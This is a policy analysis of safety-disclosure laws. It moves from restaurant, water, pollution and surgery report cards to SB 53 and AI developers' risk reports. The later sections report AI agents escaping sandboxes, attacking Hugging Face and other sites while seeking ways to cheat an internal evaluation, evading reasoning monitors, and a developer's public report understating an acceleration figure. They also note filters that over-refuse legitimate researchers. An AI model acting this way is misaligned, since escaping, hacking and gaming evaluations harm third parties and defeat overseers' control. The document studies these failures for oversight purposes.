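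The reason suppliers responded is not obvious. Their customers cannot switch to a competitor, and households drink so little of the water they buy that switching to bottled water barely reduces a supplier's sales. Bennear and Olmstead suspected that suppliers feared political pressure. They doubted that suppliers had learned anything from the reports, because suppliers already had to report violations to the state.

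Later national data suggested the opposite. In *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) found that violations fell by about 33%, and that having to publish a report mattered more than how the supplier delivered it. The improvement lasted at least four years. It did not vary with customers' income, race or politics, though it might have if pressure from voters had caused it. Baker and colleagues now think the most likely explanation is that preparing the reports led suppliers to improve their procedures, but they had no data on those procedures.

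Baker and colleagues also checked whether suppliers had gamed the reports by trading one kind of violation for another. A supplier can reduce microbes by adding disinfectant, but this creates by-products that may cause cancer, and customers seem to worry less about those. The researchers found no sign that suppliers had made this trade.

Recorded violations are still an imperfect measure of unsafe water. According to federal auditors cited by Baker and colleagues, states correctly report only 76% of health-based violations to the federal government. Earlier research also found that some suppliers sampled water in ways that avoided detecting violations. Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally because that would have required reading paper records for more than 46,000 suppliers. Random gaps in the data would make a real improvement harder to detect. But if the duty to publish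 made suppliers more inclined to avoid finding violations, part of the 33% drop does not reflect safer water.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

The measurement problem is worse in the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database to which American factories have had to report their releases of listed chemicals since 1987. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, uses Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) figures to show a 42% decline from 1988 in reported releases of the chemicals on the original list. The Center for Public Integrity's *EPA's Toxics Release Inventory doesn't offer full picture of pollution* gives a 30% decline in total reported releases between 2001 and 2010.

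Factories do not have to measure what they release. They may use engineering estimates, or subtract the amount of a chemical in their products from the amount they bought, as the National Academies' *Accuracy of Toxic Chemical Release Estimates* explains. De Marchi and Hamilton's *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with readings from EPA pollution monitors. When plants reported large drops, the monitors did not always show similar reductions. Fung and colleagues note that some companies changed only their definitions or estimation methods, and that others may have switched to unlisted chemicals that could be more toxic.

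Self-reported figures can also exaggerate a danger. Data on the EPA's website showed an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland, but a ProPublica reporter investigated and found that this alarming picture was false. Although anyone could have looked up the data, there had been no public outcry.

Even where releases fell, disclosure may not be the only cause. Bui studied petroleum refineries and concluded that disclosure may have contributed to the decline in reported releases but did not cause it alone. The Mackinac Center attributes the national decline mostly to productivity gains and better technology. The best evidence that publicity had some influence is that, according to Fung and colleagues, manufacturers promised drastic cuts nearly a year before the government first published their figures.

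### Report cards for heart surgery

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, when Pennsylvania started a similar programme. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. Early studies found that deaths after bypass surgery fell in New York, and attributed dramatic improvements in care to the published rates.

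Surgeons can also lower their death rates by turning away the sickest patients. Suppose 100 patients need surgery. Ninety are low-risk, and 2% of them will die after the operation. The other ten are very ill. Two of them will die if they have the operation and four if they don't. A surgeon who operates on everyone loses 3.8 patients on average, a death rate of 3.8%. A surgeon who turns away the ten sickest has a death rate of only 2%, but 5.8 of the original 100 patients die. Adjusting death rates for how ill patients were is meant to remove this advantage, but surgeons know more about their patients than the statisticians do.

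Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better*, followed elderly Americans admitted to hospital with heart attacks from 1987 to 1994, whether or not they had surgery, so the study included patients whom surgeons avoided. Because a heart attack is an emergency, surgeons have little influence over who is in this group. After the report cards began in New York and Pennsylvania, bypass patients there were about 4–5% less ill than before, relative to those in other states, as measured by their hospital use in the previous year. Heart-attack patients as a whole had not become healthier. Surgeons performed more bypasses, but all of the increase was among healthier patients.

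Among sicker patients, those who had been in hospital the year before, the rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4%, and the rate of second heart attacks rose by about half a point, from 5.5%. Healthier patients benefited slightly. Earlier studies had found that deaths fell, but they looked only at people who had undergone a bypass, and so only at patients whom surgeons had accepted. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at that group, they also found that deaths had fallen.

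In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

The report cards did some good, since more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them. The results cover only the first few years, and Dranove and colleagues accept that the long-run benefits could be large. Healthcare Economist's *Do Surgeons Strategically Select Patients to Improve Scores on Health Care Quality* (2012) cites a later study by Chen and Meinecke, who found that publication led providers both to select patients and to improve quality.

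### The four cases against the conditions

| | Arrives in time? | Understood? | Can people act on it? | Does the discloser respond? | Safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Restaurant grades** | Yes, at the door | Yes | Yes, by eating elsewhere | Yes, scores rose | Not established |
| **Water reports** | Partly, once a year | Partly | Barely | Yes, violations fell by about a third | Probably |
| **Toxics Release Inventory** | Seldom when people choose a home | Poorly, without expert help | Barely, short of moving or protesting | Yes, reported releases fell | Partly, but by less than reported |
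| **Heart-surgery report cards** | Seldom, and not in an emergency | Partly | Sometimes | Yes, partly by avoiding sicker patients | Not for sicker patients, at least at first |

The conditions predict these outcomes rather badly. The restaurant grades meet all of them but have no established health benefit, while the water reports meet only the last clearly and have the best evidence of improvement. One reason may be that Fung and colleagues relied heavily on the original study of Los Angeles, which Ho and colleagues call the cornerstone of their synthesis. Another is that the cycle begins with users, and a company may change its behaviour before any user does. Fung and colleagues themselves point out that food companies introduced healthier products well before nutrition labels became compulsory.

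The heart-surgery case suggests that the published figure should also be hard to improve without improving safety. A surgeon could lower a death rate by choosing lower-risk patients, and a factory could lower its reported emissions by choosing a different formula to calculate them. The water reports came closer to meeting this condition because they listed breaches of legal limits that somebody else had set.

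### What carries over to AI

An AI model report has little in common with a restaurant hygiene grade. The grade is a single letter, awarded by an inspector, that diners see when choosing where to eat. A model report is long and technical, and the developer runs most of the tests itself. The people most exposed to a catastrophe seldom read the report and could do little if they did, because they can't choose whether they are near someone else's biological weapon.

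The data sheets that American employers must provide on hazardous chemicals are a closer match to model reports. Fung and colleagues think the sheets have had little impact, partly because workers cannot easily change jobs or persuade managers to use different chemicals. They also cite a study in which workers understood only about 60% of the information in the sheets. Unions and safety committees can help workers interpret the sheets, and researchers and journalists could do the same for readers of model reports. Business customers are better able than the public to act on model reports, because they can compare developers before signing a contract.

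A regulator could try to condense model reports into grades. Fung and colleagues warn that ratings sacrifice accuracy for simplicity, and that they work only if people trust the rater and the information suits a simple formula. AI safety is hard to reduce to a formula because the same model can be well protected in one product and unprotected in another. Grading would also require inspections, which outside auditors could do. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, and New York City already requires them for hiring algorithms. But experience with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how well audits work depends heavily on who pays the auditors.

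The water suppliers offer the most hopeful lesson, because they seem to have improved without much pressure from readers. If Baker and colleagues are right about the cause, an AI developer could discover a gap in its safeguards while preparing a report that few people will read. But water suppliers already had to meet about 90 legal limits on contaminants and test for them routinely, so the new duty added publicity to strict rules. AI developers in the American states set their own thresholds and choose their own tests. They may therefore learn less from writing their reports, and they can more easily avoid recording a violation.

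Developers could also report better results without making their models safer, like the factories that reported lower emissions without cutting them. A developer can lower its reported jailbreak rate by changing which attacks it tries or how it scores the answers. Readers need to know when a method has changed and, if possible, what result the old method would have given.

AI developers could also respond to disclosure as the surgeons did. A developer that publishes only the share of dangerous requests its filter blocks can improve that figure by blocking more of everything, including questions from vaccine researchers and hospital laboratories. The figure leaves out these users, just as the surgeons' figures left out the patients they turned away. Reporting how often the filter refuses legitimate requests would reveal the problem.

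It will be harder to measure whether AI disclosure laws prevent harm than it was in any of the four cases. Los Angeles averaged 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year in the late 1990s, and researchers still could not reliably tell whether the grades had reduced them. The state AI laws are meant to prevent catastrophes so rare that a decade without one would be very little evidence that the laws work. Researchers will have to look at intermediate results instead, such as whether developers find and fix more weaknesses before release.

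## What has AI safety disclosure revealed so far, and what has it missed?

Two disputes involving OpenAI show how SB 53 has worked since it took effect in January 2026. In the first, a watchdog compared the company's model reports with its safety framework and alleged that a promised risk assessment was missing. In the second, experimental OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked another company, and California's attorney general sued. In both disputes, critics could point to commitments OpenAI had published. But the public got no warning of the attack from any report required by SB 53, and the act did not require OpenAI to report the attack afterwards.

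### The missing risk tiers

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had just released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk under its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Midas argued that this rating required safeguards against misalignment before release, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework required the safeguards only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report.

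This reply shows a problem with letting companies write their own rules. When a developer clarifies a commitment on the day it applies, it may be explaining what it always meant or weakening the commitment. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify a material change to its framework, but outsiders can't easily tell a change from a clarification.

Midas made a broader allegation in September, about a newer document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026, is its official safety framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI defines the last of these as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and describes three tiers of it:

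- At tier 1, a model deceives people only in narrow situations where testers prompt it heavily.
- At tier 2, it roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning.
- At tier 3, it surpasses the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

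OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that none of the three system cards assigned the model a tier for any risk or mentioned the tiers. Midas alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026.

The system cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra rated risks under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But according to Midas, the framework does not assess loss of control, so the cards did not rate this danger, which had dominated the news since July.

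OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with legal requirements.

Midas has a reasonable case on the text, though a court could decide either way. OpenAI wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and that it documents its assessment results in the transparency report that SB 53 requires. The act requires developers to publish a summary of those results. If OpenAI assigned Astra a tier, the tier looks like a result that belonged in the report. If it assigned none, it may not have followed its own procedure. But OpenAI promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and called most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It did not expressly promise in the framework to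 publish a model's tier.

The omission matters because OpenAI published some of the evidence that a tier would depend on. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, mostly in tests where researchers had told them to try. It also found Astra less likely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions. The first finding resembles part of the description of tier 2, although evading one kind of monitor when told to falls short of reliably evading several. Readers can tell from this that Astra might be near tier 2, but not whether OpenAI thought so or what it would have done about it.

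No official action over the missing tiers is publicly known. Even if the attorney general sued and proved three violations of SB 53, OpenAI would pay at most $3 million.

Outsiders have made similar comparisons for other developers. In July 2026, Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reported that Google users appeared to have had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days, while Google pointed to its evaluation of the previous model. The article also describes how xAI published a framework in August 2025 that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that had scored 71.9%, and argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

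xAI faced no penalty because SB 53 was not yet in force. Under the act, the same release would be easier to prosecute than OpenAI's missing tiers, because 71.9 is clearly more than 50. But this example may lead some developers to leave numbers out of their frameworks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). According to California's later complaint, as summarised in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), about 1,200 agents took part in a shared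 message board, and some 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. They took about 17,600 hostile actions over roughly two and a half days.

OpenAI said it learned of the attack, and that it had lost control of the agents, only when Hugging Face told it days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

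OpenAI disclosed the attack that month. In August its staff gave further details at Black Hat, a security conference, including that the agents had coordinated through message boards without human involvement. The company says it has since published a detailed technical report and an independent report that it commissioned. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish any of this information.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the attack fell below the act's threshold for reporting an incident. Most of the act's definition of a critical safety incident requires injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, and this attack is not known to have caused either. The remaining clause covers models that deceive their developers, and requires that the incident show a higher risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents attacked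 another company unnoticed, which could count as deception, but a model can escape weak monitoring without deceiving anyone. Whether the attack showed a higher risk of catastrophe is also a matter of judgement.

New York's and Illinois's shorter deadline would have made no difference, because those states use the same definition. A report also would not have informed the public directly, because incident reports go to the state in confidence.

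The act's other documents were also unlikely to give a warning. A transparency report is due when a developer releases a model, but these agents ran on experimental versions. OpenAI wrote that its framework's risk assessments apply to models it has deployed externally and "in some cases" to internal ones. It also wrote that its security measures include running models in sandboxes with outbound connections restricted by default, but a reader in June could not have checked this.

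State officials may have known more, because SB 53 requires developers to send them confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. But OpenAI could not have told them about escapes it had not noticed. The attorney general alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already left the testing environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. If so, better monitoring might have prevented the attack, while a stricter duty to report would have helped only if it had made OpenAI look for those signs.

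OpenAI's published risk thresholds did lead to one visible decision. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, less than a month after the Black Hat conference the company announced that Astra had reached its critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it could add stronger security controls. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for development to stop at that level until safeguards met a stricter standard, so the announcement let outsiders ask which work had continued, and why.

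### How other incidents came to light

Other developers soon disclosed attacks by their own models, as ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) records. Anthropic reported that its models had hacked three organisations during testing, and Meta reported that one of its models had reached the internet and hacked another company. Google confirmed that Gemini, its main model, had hacked three companies in May. The security startup Irregular was running the tests in these cases, and its spokesperson said Meta's incident involved a test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

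When OpenAI reviewed its agents' internet use, it also found that they had interacted unexpectedly with several US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It found no evidence of a breach.

| Incident | How it became known |
|---|---|
| **Google:** Gemini hacks three companies in May 2026 | Google confirmed it after an inquiry by *The Wall Street Journal* |
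| **OpenAI:** an agent enters an Australian government health-statistics portal on 18 June | Australia's prime minister announced it in September |
| **OpenAI:** agents attack Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face told OpenAI, which then disclosed it |
| **Anthropic:** models hack three organisations during testing | Anthropic disclosed it |
| **Meta:** a model hacks another company during testing | Meta disclosed it about a week after Anthropic's announcement |
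| **Apparently OpenAI:** agents try and fail to hack a US Education Department website | Transluce, an independent research lab, found it |

As far as the public record shows, none of these incidents came to light through a report that SB 53 requires. Victims, journalists, a foreign government and outside researchers exposed some of them, and the companies volunteered the rest after the Hugging Face attack had drawn wide attention to the subject. This list is incomplete, and confidential reports could have revealed other incidents to the state. Still, the examples suggest that the thresholds for reporting incidents are too high to catch the failures that have happened.

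In the Australian case, the portal held only aggregate data, and the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal the breach, which happened weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If anyone had detected and reported the breach immediately, OpenAI would have had reason to examine its test environments before July.

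Google's tests took place even earlier. Kolt and colleagues favour a duty to report near misses. If Google knew in May what its model had done, such a duty could have let the state warn other companies that used the same testing firm.

Publicity may have affected how OpenAI behaved. On 25 September, the day after it disclosed the visits to government websites, it announced a pause in training its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October. By 30 September it had also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. OpenAI's internal review was already under way, so it might have done both without public pressure. The pause lasted six days, a short time to correct a problem that had gone unnoticed for weeks.

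### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office began investigating OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). Bonta already had some influence over the company because he was among the officials who approved its 2025 restructuring under a binding agreement. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). His office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September 2026, and on 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

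California's suit against OpenAI rests on two laws that are older and more general than SB 53 (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that endangers the community at large. The complaint's title page cites both and does not mention SB 53.

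An important part of the case concerns what OpenAI told the public. The California Attorney General calls three kinds of assurance misleading:

- that OpenAI had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products, including robust monitoring;
- that it tested models in sandboxes secure enough to stop them from breaking out and causing damage;
- that it ran its experimental testing under strict control and constant oversight.

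The state alleges that, during testing and training, OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections that it gives its public models. It also alleges that the company never implemented the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. No court has ruled on these allegations. A prosecutor would find it harder to show that OpenAI's practice fell short if the company had never put its intended practice in writing.

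The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that was not public before. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only roughly a third of these incidents, 27 according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) or 28 according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026).

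The larger number is hard to judge because it could include both serious attacks and agents that merely visited a website they should not have. It also means little without the number of test runs. Eighty failures in a thousand runs would point to very poor containment, while eighty in a hundred million might be mostly rare accidents. Outsiders would need a list of the incidents with some measure of severity to tell these apart, and the state says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all of them.

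According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this alleged obstruction as a main part of the case. If the allegation is true, even an official with subpoena powers has struggled to get the information, and OpenAI probably would not have volunteered it in a summary.

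OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. In a statement that Smalley quotes from CNBC, a spokesperson said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct misaligned behaviour since the attack. They cited the two published reports, notices to affected organisations, stronger safeguards in its research systems and a new framework for disclosing further incidents. OpenAI also objected that the suit "appears to single out" one company for a problem that every major AI lab has found. The statement as quoted does not address the figure of more than 80.

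The two accounts are partly compatible, because a company can publish a long report on its worst incident and still withhold a list of the others. OpenAI's complaint of being singled out has some merit, given what Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed, but it would not excuse a misleading statement if the state proves one. Bonta repeated the accusation in his newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI had put "growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

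The general laws suit this case better than SB 53 does in at least one respect. SB 53's ban on false statements covers catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, so the state would have to connect each statement to one of these. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it can challenge a misleading claim about sandboxes without showing that anyone risked mass casualties. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with up to $1 million per violation under SB 53. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). The total could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement, or every person who received one. The state is also asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make it give up money it gained, which could matter more to the company than the penalties.

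Private organisations can use the Unfair Competition Law too. Four days before the state sued, four nonprofits filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They are asking for a court order but not damages. Their examples include a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder, and an attempt by OpenAI's agents to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. They also cite press reports that companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of possible loss-of-control events. These claims are also untested in court, and the larger counts probably mix trivial events with serious ones.

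The federal government is also relying on consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. According to Axios, the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives under its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. The inquiry does not establish that either company broke the law, but it shows that a company's public safety claims can create legal risk even though the United States has no federal disclosure statute for frontier AI.

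### Proposals to widen the law

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake. SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, though. The shutdown switch it required would have helped only once someone noticed that a model needed shutting down, and OpenAI did not notice for days. But the bill's threat of liability might have led the company to invest in monitoring earlier.

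In a LinkedIn post on 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had lobbied against a year earlier. It proposed that the act require developers to watch new models during training and evaluation for signs of serious trouble, such as hacking into a computer or reading confidential data. It also asked for stricter security rules covering all of a model's development.

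This proposal addresses the main failure in the Hugging Face case, which was that nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. It would also make it harder for a developer to avoid an incident report by not examining its own records. But a monitoring duty alone would not have made the attack reportable. Legislators would also have to broaden the definition of a critical safety incident, for example to include any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, whether or not anyone is hurt. That definition would have covered the attacks by Google's, Anthropic's and Meta's models too. It would also produce many more reports, some about minor events, so the state would need staff who could sort them.

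Critics suspect OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could act as a "moat" because established companies can bear the costs more easily than new ones, though he added that the protections might be necessary all the same. OpenAI had made much the same argument about small companies when it opposed state rules in 2025, and it said that improving security in its own testing and training had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Kimura's objection would be weak if the new duties applied only to companies above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, and much stronger if legislators extended them to smaller developers.

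OpenAI has also proposed a federal framework that would include audits and reports and override state AI laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that Congress could remove the state laws before a federal system works. It points out that the proposal attaches evaluation, whistleblower and liability rules to "severe risk" without defining the term. There are also no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, and under the plan a federal centre would develop them later with the companies it would measure. If Congress enacted the override first, SB 53 could be lost, along with OpenAI's suggested improvements to it.

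## What do outside reviewers find that developers' own reports leave out?

Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents without access to the company's test environments. A few reviewers have had more access. METR, the evaluator that questioned Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, has read unredacted risk reports, interviewed staff and analysed internal data. Government institutes have tested models before release. These reviewers have found four kinds of gap in what developers publish.

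The simplest omission that outside reviewers find is a risk that nobody tested. A developer may also run a test that does not support its conclusion, or describe sound evidence as more reassuring than it is. The company itself may have failed in a way that no model test can detect, as Anthropic did when it left its bioweapon filters off for contractors. Anyone with the published report can look for a missing risk, but checking the wording requires the unredacted report, and uncovering an organisational failure usually requires company records or staff who are willing to talk.

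### Missing risks and weak tests

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that the company left cyberattacks out of its core threats, but understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own. Two weeks before the report came out, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The report partly covers the danger of cyberattacks, because a model that attacks on its own initiative would count as misaligned, but it would not cover a criminal who used the model to attack a hospital.

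METR found a less obvious omission in Anthropic's previous report, from February. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its May review, METR (2026) objected that AI could greatly speed up research long before it fully automated it, and that this could also be dangerous. In its August report, Anthropic addressed such a speed-up directly and listed an updated threshold for automated research among its changes, though METR's criticism may not have been the reason.

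The February report also relied on the staff survey, a weak test. METR criticised its small sample, question framing and coarse answer options, and noted that its own earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated replies to such surveys. Even if all 16 employees had given the reassuring answer and Anthropic had picked them at random, as many as 17% of their colleagues could still have disagreed, by the calculation used earlier for clean test records.

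Anthropic had also counted one missing reply as a "no". Excluding that person raises the figure only from 17% to 18%, which hardly affects the argument. But the mistake shows that nobody had carefully checked the summary against the replies, and readers of the published report could not have checked it themselves.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests suggested that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do research unaided in key fields, and nobody had reported it doing so since its release. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. That is a problem for the next model, because the developer will have to judge it without months of public use to draw on.

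The review led to corrections. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and published a second review of the planned changes, but advised readers to start with the first, which assessed what Anthropic had originally written. In March, METR (2026) had similarly reviewed two versions of a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. Without the earlier reviews, readers would see only the stronger, revised versions of Anthropic's case.

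### The October review of misalignment

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of the section in which Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low". The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but made no redactions. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR made small improvements to wording and method but changed none of its conclusions.

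Anthropic bases its case on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that undetected, severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It gives four reasons for the claim about misalignment, drawn from its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It concludes from each reason only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

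Four moderate reasons can support a strong conclusion if they are unlikely to be wrong together. But a model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could mislead researchers in several of these areas at once, and Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the section's limitations. The October review is a better check on Anthropic's argument than on the facts, because a reviewer can examine this kind of reasoning from the report alone but has to rely on Anthropic's account of what its monitoring caught and how its experiments went.

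METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report on the same danger in March, with access to some non-public evidence. It accepted Anthropic's overall rating but suspected that some misbehaviour had escaped detection, and recommended deeper tests.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report's section on automated research, meaning AI that helps build its own successors, shows how much can depend on a few words. If such AI speeds up development enough, a company's models could become dangerous before anyone has worked out how to control them. Anthropic's safety policy therefore has an early-warning threshold, which SiliconANGLE quotes as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". A company reaches this threshold when it makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

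In the public version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It said it was less confident of this than before. Its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further improvement.

METR also read the private version of Anthropic's report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

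The public sentence fairly described the central estimate, but 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold, and estimates of this kind are uncertain by far more than that. Someone who read the public version would probably have thought Anthropic was safely below the threshold, whereas the private version would have left a reader thinking it might be on either side. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

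A prosecutor would have trouble using SB 53's ban on misleading statements against wording like this, because the wording matched the company's best guess. Outsiders also could not have noticed the difference without seeing both versions.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The threshold is meant as an early warning, so models can cross it while the risk is still low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not present her view as its official one, went further. After reading METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the models appeared to have crossed the threshold already (reported in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI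 in 2027*, 2026).

Anthropic said on 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. Its policy counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration. The company said it based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It therefore did not concede that METR was right about July.

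METR's review may have influenced the filing, which came five days later. Anthropic also had to consider its legal duties to investors. If the July models had crossed the line, the public heard about it almost four months late. At twice the old pace, that delay allows nearly eight months' worth of progress.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR reviewed the August section as part of a larger project, which it published the same day under the title *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The project asked whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any increase was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. They held about fifteen interviews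 and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no payment for the work.

The data included scores for unreleased models and the dates on which most employees had begun to use them. METR neither requested nor received access to the models. Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. But adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from the 1.7 in an earlier system card to about 1.9.

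METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. To calculate the acceleration, METR divided the rate at which scores had risen since October 2025 by the earlier rate. For example, if scores had risen by 10 points a year before and 19 points a year since, the acceleration would be 1.9.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
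|---|---|
| **Anthropic's public report, August** | "Not yet" 2 |
| **METR's calculation from one indicator in the private report** | 1.97 |
| **Index scores of Anthropic's models since October 2025** | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| **The same, with other reasonable choices of method** | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| **Index scores of all developers' models** | 1.4 |
| **METR's overall judgement** | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

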